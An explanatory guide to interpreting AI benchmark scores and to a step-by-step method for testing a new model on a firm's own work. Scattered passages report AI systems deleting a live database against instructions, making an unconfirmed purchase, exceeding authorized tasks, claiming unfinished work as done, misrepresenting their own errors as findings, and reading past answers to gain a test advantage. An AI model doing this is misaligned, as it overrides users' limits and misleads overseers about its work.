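The two numbers differ widely for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives its accuracy at maximum effort as 79% and its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, as 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because that rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the 21% of questions it didn't get right. A reader who saw only the 57% might think that most of its answers were wrong.

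A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate, and one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On the test's first edition, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, more than it got right. In the current edition, the tiny model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, 8%.

The leading models' rates differ widely. Artificial Analysis reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort on November 17, 2026, when the model was second on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reported 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Both results are from version 1.1 of the test, so they are comparable. The test has a weight of 5% in the index, so the gap of 48 percentage points is worth 2.4 index points.

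GPT-6.2 Astra was still about two points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon in the total, so its strengths elsewhere more than made up for its guessing. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate on the factual questions, so GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was at most 79%, and at least 12% of its answers must have been wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of wrong answers was at most 11% and probably much lower, since it answered many of the questions correctly.

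Comparisons with earlier reports need more care because the questions have changed. The 51% in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) came from the old set, so it does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than its predecessor did. The rate also depends on effort. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is only 4%, about the same as that of Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, noted that Argon had the lower rate of the two at launch.

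Whether a buyer should prefer the model that knows more or the one that guesses less depends on what a wrong answer costs. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer and adds one for each correct answer, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above

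*L* / (1 + *L*)

For a pharmacist who thinks a wrong dose is four times as bad as a correct one is useful, an answer is worth using only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct. A hypothetical cautious model with an accuracy of 60% and a hallucination rate of 11% answers about 4% of questions wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2 beats it by 67 to 56 on the net score, which deducts one point for each wrong answer. If each wrong answer deducts four points, the cautious model leads by 42 to 31. The two are level at a deduction of 2.5 points.

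Jackson and colleagues found that a high score on the Intelligence Index did not reliably mean few factual errors. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index of the time and badly on AA-Omniscience, while Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did the opposite. The leading models in the six subject areas came from three different developers, so a hospital and a software company might reasonably choose different models. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads both the index and AA-Omniscience's net score.

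The test measures memory, so it is less relevant to a firm that gives the model its own documents, where the danger is an answer that misreads the source or cites something that isn't in it. Harvey LAB-AA, the legal test that checks each document against its sources, is closer to that use.

### Harmless failures and costly ones

Suppose a company is choosing between two models to process 1,000 supplier invoices a month. The first leaves 50 unprocessed, and each takes $20 of a clerk's time to fix. The second fails on only 20, but in two of those cases it pays $10,000 to the wrong company each time. The second model has the higher success rate, 98% compared with 95%, but its failures cost over $20,000 a month unless the company gets the money back, while the first model's cost $1,000.

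An index would rank the second model higher, because component scores reflect the number of failures and not their consequences. AutomationBench-AA gives a zero for broken guardrails and FrontierCode gives a zero for failed blocking checks, which is closer to how a manager would judge the work.

Even under these rules, a task's score can't fall below zero, so a model that overwrites a customer's records scores the same on that task as one that does nothing. AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks and a 5% weight in the index, so breaking a guardrail on one task lowers a model's index score by less than a hundredth of a point.

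Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying how often a model breaks a rule by how serious the violations are (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high), then subtracting the result from 1. They leave this score out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%.

That is a sensible decision, but the scale is too narrow for budgeting. It counts a serious violation as only four times as bad as a trivial one, while the ratio in the invoice example is 500 to one. A buyer can get a better estimate by multiplying what each kind of failure would cost the firm by how often it happens.

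### Where to find evidence on conduct

The most damaging failures often involve an agent doing something nobody authorized. Rabanser and colleagues list several real cases. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

Buyers are unlikely to discover rare, harmful behavior in a short trial. If an agent does something disastrous once in 500 tasks on average, a trial of 100 tasks has an 82% chance of missing it. Capability indices don't help much either, since they mostly measure whether the work was right.

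The main public source is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and known risks. (Google calls its version a model card.) The relevant sections, on alignment or agent safety, may report how often the model went beyond its authorized task, took a destructive action, or said it had finished work that it hadn't, and whether it obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document.

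The developer chooses these tests and writes the card, and rival developers use different scenarios, so a 3% misbehavior rate in one card may not be better than a 5% rate in another. Comparing a model with its predecessor on the same test is more useful. The scenarios are often designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, and those rates will be higher than in ordinary work. A company that plans to let an agent send payments should also check whether the developer tested it with similar permissions, because a model that could only write text in the test could not have misused a bank account.

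## How to evaluate a new model release

Most teams with AI agents in their products can't tell whether a new model improves those agents, according to *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of an online session for such teams. A team can find out by testing the model on its own past work. An index or a system card won't settle the question, because both are based on other people's tasks. The nine steps below explain how to run the test.

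### Published guidance

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. The draft calls its practices preliminary and invites comments from procurement specialists as well as engineers. One reply, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), refers NIST to the Princeton team's research on how reliable AI agents are.

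*Best Practice* (2026) builds on the draft. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union published it in July as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is for outside testers who run existing tests, and it does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results, which are the parts a buyer needs most.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* is the most useful practical guide to building a test. Anthropic gains when customers upgrade quickly, but its advice works just as well for testing a competitor's model.

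Free software can do much of the routine work of testing a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework with components for datasets, agents, tools and scoring, a viewer for run logs, and more than 200 ready-made tests. Anthropic advises teams to pick a framework quickly and spend their effort on the test tasks.

### The example

The accounts team of a hypothetical wholesaler reconciles 500 supplier statements a month. An AI model compares each statement with the company's ledger, lists the differences and their causes, and drafts an email to the supplier. An accountant then checks the work in about six minutes, which costs $5. Reconciling a statement entirely by hand would take 42 minutes and cost $35.

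The team uses a model called Current, and a model called New has just come out with a higher index score. Current costs $1.27 per statement and New costs $10.04, which are the October costs per index task of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. All other figures for the team and its models are invented.

### 1. Record what each score refers to

The team records the index version, effort setting, harness and date for every score it looks at. All the scores here are from index version 5.0.1 at maximum effort, in the publisher's harness, on December 1, 2026.

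The team may find that it has no comparable totals. When Raschka updated his gallery of 110 models on November 2, 87 had pages at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a total on version 5.0. A company's current model is often older, so it may have a score only on the previous version. Some totals are also estimates, because the publisher has not finished its own tests.

In that case the team can compare the two models on the components that both versions share. Versions 4.3 and 5 of the Artificial Analysis index both include the three office tests, which an accounts team cares about most.

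### 2. Reweight the components that resemble the work

Artificial Analysis's Finance & Accounting Index is a sensible starting point. Its score is 30% AA-Briefcase, 25% factual knowledge of business and finance, 15% HLE-Diamond, 15% avoiding made-up answers, 10% AutomationBench-AA and 5% GDP.pdf.

Reconciling a statement depends on the files, with little need for remembered facts or academic reasoning. The team therefore drops the knowledge questions and HLE-Diamond and gives more weight to workflows and documents. It fixes these weights before it looks at any scores:

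| Component | Team's weight | Current | New | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase, converted to 0–100 | 30% | 58 | 62 | 45 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 30% | 70 | 72 | 66 |
| GDP.pdf | 25% | 24 | 31 | 18 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 15% | 50 | 45 | 85 |
| Team's weighted score | | 51.9 | 54.7 | 50.6 |
| Published index total | | 50 | 57 | 36 |

Budget is a small, cheap model that trails New by 21 points on the published index but by only 4 on the team's version. Almost half of that change comes from the last component, where Budget does well because it declines questions it can't answer. Without that component, the gap on the team's version would be about 12 points. The table gives enough reason to keep considering Budget, but not enough to choose between the three models.

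More specific results can help too. Artificial Analysis splits AutomationBench-AA into six business areas, including finance. If the 657 tasks are spread evenly, about 110 are finance tasks, so a model's finance score has a standard error of about 4 points.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a Decision Index, which includes a test called AA-Paperclip. In this test, the model has to extract facts from 1,500 documents, including receipts and invoices, and make decisions about each one. For a team that codes invoices, this is closer to the job than anything in the Intelligence Index.

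### 3. Shortlist two to four models, including a cheaper one

The team shortlists Current, New and Budget. Every extra model adds hundreds of outputs to grade, and a long list also makes the winner look better than it is. With ten equally good models and 310 tasks, luck alone would make the best score about 2.6 percentage points too high.

Prices differ so much that a cheaper model is nearly always worth including in the evaluation. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the cost of an AA-Briefcase task ranged from $0.04 to more than $31, a difference of about 800-fold. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored only about 90 Elo points below Claude Opus 4.8 at less than a quarter of the cost. On the usual Elo scale, a 90-point gap means GLM-5.2 would win about 37% of comparisons between the two.

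A higher price doesn't guarantee better work. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reported that Claude Fable 5 came first in a test of how well agents follow company policies, at $4.24 per task. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did worse but cost more, at $7.22 and $5.39 per task.

### 4. Collect past tasks and write the acceptance criteria

The team draws 310 statements from the past year. It draws them at random because it wants to predict how much of its ordinary work each model will get right.

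Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. This is good advice for improving an agent but a poor way to compare models. A test made up only of tasks the current model has failed would favor any other model.

The team also collects 40 difficult statements, such as blurry scans, statements in two currencies and statements from a supplier that has merged with another. It scores these separately because mixing them into the main test would distort the forecast. Suppose hard cases were a fifth of the test but only a twentieth of the real work. A model that gets 93% of ordinary cases and 53% of hard ones right would score 85% on the test and 91% on the real work.

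Ten of the 40 tasks are impossible to complete, for example because a page of the statement is missing. The model should say what is missing and stop. The harness has to allow this, as AA-Briefcase does with a tool that lets the model abandon a task and give a reason.

Each impossible statement in a test needs a similar one that can be completed, because a test with only impossible statements would reward a model that always gives up. Anthropic learned this when it tested whether Claude searched the web when it should. A test with only questions that needed a search would have rewarded a model that searches for almost everything, so Anthropic added questions that needed no search.

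Folders from past work can also contain the answers. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier attempts. So the accounts team has to restore each folder to how it looked on the day the statement arrived, without the finished reconciliation. It should also check what each provider does with uploaded data, since the statements include suppliers' bank details.

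The team writes the acceptance criteria before it runs any model. An accountant will reject a reconciliation if it:

- misses a difference of more than $10 or gets its amount wrong
- cites an invoice that is not in the files
- fails to mention a duplicate invoice or a change in the supplier's bank details
- posts an entry or sends an email without approval

Poor layout and a stiff tone are worth noting, but they are not reasons for rejection.

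The third criterion is whether the model notices things nobody asked it to look for. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of professional tax work, includes a client who asks whether to sell her home in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date lets her exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax, but she would lose that exclusion if the sale slipped past August 2027. OpenAI's Astra never mentioned the deadline in five attempts, while Claude Opus mentioned it every time. A grader who checked only the answer to her question would have passed both models.

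Two accountants should grade the same 20 outputs separately to see whether the criteria are clear. Anthropic says a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It also warns that a task is usually broken if a strong model fails it on every attempt.

A yes-or-no verdict on whether the team would accept a model's work is more useful than the average share of criteria met. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The leading models met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models in its experiment too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

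In November, Hong found that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees either, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index.

Finally, the team commits in writing to switch to New only if New has a lower total cost per statement, calculated with the formula in step 7, and makes no unauthorized payment or posting. The International Network recommends this practice, called preregistration, in which testers agree on their method and goals before they collect data.

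### How many tasks the test needs

The number of tasks needed depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. By the usual standard, if the models are equally good, the test should wrongly find a difference only 5% of the time (5% significance). If one is better by the amount the team cares about, the test should detect it 80% of the time (80% power).

If each model gets its own set of tasks, the number needed per model is about

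7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For acceptance rates of 85% and 90%, the formula gives about 680 tasks per model.

Giving both models the same tasks usually takes far fewer, because only the tasks on which they disagree help to separate them. If accountants accept one model's work and reject the other's on a share *d* of the tasks, the number needed is about

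7.85 × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the models disagree on 10% of tasks, the team needs about 310. In the table below, the weaker model does better than the stronger one on 2.5% of the shared tasks:

| Acceptance rates | Separate tasks, per model | Shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 85% and 90% | 680 | 310 |
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 120 |
| 70% and 90% | 60 | 50 |

A test of 20 to 50 tasks can detect only differences of about 20 points or more, and two strong models are usually much closer than that. Anthropic recommends tests of this size for early development, when each change to an agent tends to have a large effect, and says that mature agents may need larger ones.

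Testing both models on the same tasks doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed if the models' failures are unrelated. With acceptance rates of 85% and 90%, they would then disagree on 22% of tasks, and the team would need about 690 tasks. Real models' failures probably overlap more. Toloka found that when models from two developers both failed a task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. The team can estimate the disagreement rate from its first 50 tasks and adjust the size of the test.

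Rare failures need a different calculation. If a model has no failures in *n* independent tasks, its true failure rate is probably below about 3 / *n*. For example, 100 tasks without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 tasks without a failure. Running 20 tasks five times each doesn't count as 100 independent tasks.

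Epoch AI tested models on only 11 tasks. By the same calculation, if a model produces no acceptable work in 11 attempts, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as 24%. That result is enough to rule out leaving the model unsupervised, but it is weak evidence of how close the model is to being useful.

Counting disagreements is enough for a simple test like this one. For tests with repeated runs and tasks of very different difficulty, NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each task's difficulty separately from the AI model's ability. In NIST's trial on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks, this method often measured the uncertainty more precisely.

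### 5. Run the models in the production setup

The team runs each model in the software it will use, at the effort setting it intends to pay for. It starts every task in a clean folder so that files left over from one attempt can't affect the next.

Current has an advantage because the team has spent a year adjusting its prompts to suit that model. New may need different instructions, so the team spends the same amount of time adjusting the prompts for each model, using 50 extra statements that are not in the final test. The International Network calls tuning and testing on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

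As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. With 360 statements, that would leave only 72 to 108 for the final test, far too few to detect a five-point difference. A buyer who adjusts only a few prompts should reverse the shares, using 20% to 30% for tuning and 70% to 80% for the final test.

The team starts with a few statements and reads the full record of each attempt before running the rest. The records can expose mistakes in the test itself. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a research benchmark. The grader had, for example, rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the bugs and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

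A fault in the harness can also make a new model look better than it is. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer who measured a large gain from a newer model. The model had started to limit the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When the engineer fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared. A company in this position could get much of the benefit by fixing its own software, without paying for a new model.

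The team runs the 310 ordinary statements once each, because adding tasks improves the comparison more than repeating them does. It runs the 40 hard ones five times each to see which failures recur. A failure in all five attempts points to a blind spot, as Astra's missed deadline did, and the team can send similar cases to a person.

### 6. Grade the work without knowing which model did it

The team removes the models' names, shuffles the outputs and mixes in some reconciliations that accountants did by hand. The human work shows how strict the graders are. In METR's study, for instance, maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written fixes that their own projects had once approved.

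The accountants accept 264 of Current's 310 reconciliations (85%), 279 of New's (90%) and 242 of Budget's (78%). They accept New's work and reject Current's on 23 statements, and do the reverse on 8. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. New is therefore probably better than Current, but the size of the difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 8.5 points.

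Grading 930 outputs at six minutes each takes a person 93 hours, so testers may want a model to do the grading. The International Network and Anthropic both say testers should check a model judge's grades against human grades. Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" and having it grade each criterion separately.

The overall rate of agreement is a poor way to check a judge. If accountants accept 88% of outputs, a judge that accepts everything will agree with them 88% of the time. The team needs to know how often the judge accepts outputs that the accountants rejected. A random sample of 100 outputs would contain only about 12 rejected ones, so the team should add more of them to the sample.

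A lenient judge also makes differences between models harder to detect. Suppose it accepts 98% of the good work and 40% of the bad. It would then accept 92.2% of New's reconciliations and 89.3% of Current's, shrinking a five-point gap to about three points. If each model were tested on different tasks, the team would need about 1,560 tasks per model to detect the gap, compared with 680 if the graders were accurate.

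One remedy is to have people grade a random sample that the judge has also graded, then use the judge's errors on that sample to correct its results on the rest. The International Network mentions a formal version of this method called prediction-powered inference.

### 7. Compare the total cost

The expected cost of a task is

model cost + review cost + failure rate × cost of a failure

The failure rate is 1 minus the acceptance rate. For the accounts team, the result depends mostly on what a failure costs:

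| | Current | New | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cost | $1.27 | $10.04 | $0.20 |
| Review cost | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Failure rate | 15% | 10% | 22% |
| Total if a failure costs $35 | $11.52 | $18.54 | $12.90 |
| Total if a failure costs $175 | $32.52 | $32.54 | $43.70 |
| Total if a failure costs $400 | $66.27 | $55.04 | $93.20 |

New costs $8.77 more per statement than Current and prevents a failure on 5% of statements, so it pays for itself only if a failure costs more than $8.77 / 0.05, or about $175. Because the five-point difference is uncertain, the break-even point could be from about $100 to $580.

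If the reviewer catches every failure, each one costs $35, the price of redoing the work by hand, and Current is clearly the better choice. But if the reviewer misses one failure in ten, and each missed one costs the company $1,500 in duplicate or wrong payments, the average failure costs 0.9 × $35 + 0.1 × $1,500, or $181.50, which is just above the break-even point. The choice of model therefore depends on what share of failures the reviewers catch, which no index measures.

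The team should also compare the models with manual work. If its accountants make mistakes on 4% of statements and a failure costs $400, manual work costs $35 + 0.04 × $400, or $51. That is less than the cost of using either Current or New, so the team should not use any of the three models for those statements.

OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* similarly argues that the economics of the full task should determine the choice of model. It adds that an expensive model may be the best value even for routine requests if it gets them right in one pass. The formula shows when that is true. For this team, with failures at $35 each, New would cost $15.04 per statement even if it never failed, more than Current's $11.52.

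A team should measure model costs in its own runs. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* noted that two published cost comparisons of those models contradicted each other, because cost depends on the prompts, effort setting, harness and discounts for repeated input. Those discounts can change a lot between releases. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's list price was 20% lower than its predecessor's, but the price of repeated input fell by 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens.

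### 8. Try the model on live work

Suppose the team finds that each failure costs about $300, so it decides to adopt New. For two weeks, New processes every incoming statement, but the accountants use only Current's work. This exposes problems that the test missed, such as a new supplier's file format, without putting payments at risk.

Next, New takes over a random tenth of the statements, then half, then all. Accountants review every output until New has handled about 300 in a row without a serious error, which suggests a serious-error rate below 1%. After that, they can review a sample. Reviewing 100 statements a month would give them an 87% chance of seeing at least one case of an error that affects 2% of statements.

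A live trial is a slow way to confirm that New is better than Current. If each model gets half of the 500 monthly statements, the team would need almost three months to reach 680 per model. The trial is more useful for finding unexpected failures.

Reviewers tend to become less careful when nearly everything they see is correct. The team can measure this by adding a few statements with deliberate errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. That count also gives the team a better figure for the cost formula, because the choice between Current and New depended on how many failures reviewers miss.

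### 9. Keep the test private and run it again

The team should keep its test questions and answers off the internet and out of its prompts. NIST is following the same principle in a new testing program that uses blind data, which models have not seen before the test. The program will focus first on models that work with images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

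Even if a private test never leaks, a team can spoil it by changing its prompts every time it sees the results, because the prompts gradually come to fit those 310 statements. To prevent this, the team can replace about 80 of the statements each quarter with new random ones. It can compare a new model with an old one on the statements both have been tested on, and add failures from live work to the separate set of hard cases.

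The team should repeat the test when it changes the model, the effort setting, the prompts, the harness or the company that hosts the model. It should also rerun Current each time, because the score from last spring reflects the setup used then. Tasks that Current always gets right are also useful, because a sudden drop in the score on them usually means something has broken.

The second test takes much less work than the first because the tasks, criteria and software already exist. Anthropic says that teams with such tests can upgrade in days, while teams without them need weeks of testing.

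### When an index is enough

The main test costs the accounts team about $8,200, of which $4,650 is for grading and the rest for running the three models. If failures cost $35 each and the team would otherwise have upgraded to New, the test saves $3,510 a month and pays for itself in less than three months. A company with 40 statements a month would save only $281 a month and need more than two years to recover the cost. Several newer models would be available by then, so that company should use the published component results to choose a model instead.

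Buyers can also rely on published results when mistakes cost little. If someone reads and edits every output anyway, as with meeting notes or routine emails, a failure may cost $2 of that person's time. A model whose outputs are accepted five percentage points more often then saves 10 cents per task, so a cheap model with a decent score is usually the right choice.

A buyer doesn't need a full test if one model is at least as good on every relevant component and costs less, as GPT-6.1 Sol was when it replaced GPT-6 Sol. The test is also unnecessary if one model leads by more than about 20 index points and the buyer's work resembles the index's tasks.

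Even then, it is worth spending an afternoon testing the new model on 20 past tasks. If it has a problem that affects a tenth of the work, such as writing dates in the wrong format, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 tasks will reveal it.

The full procedure is necessary when the model will act without review, when a single mistake could cost thousands of dollars, or when the work, such as tax letters in Polish, is unlike the published tests.
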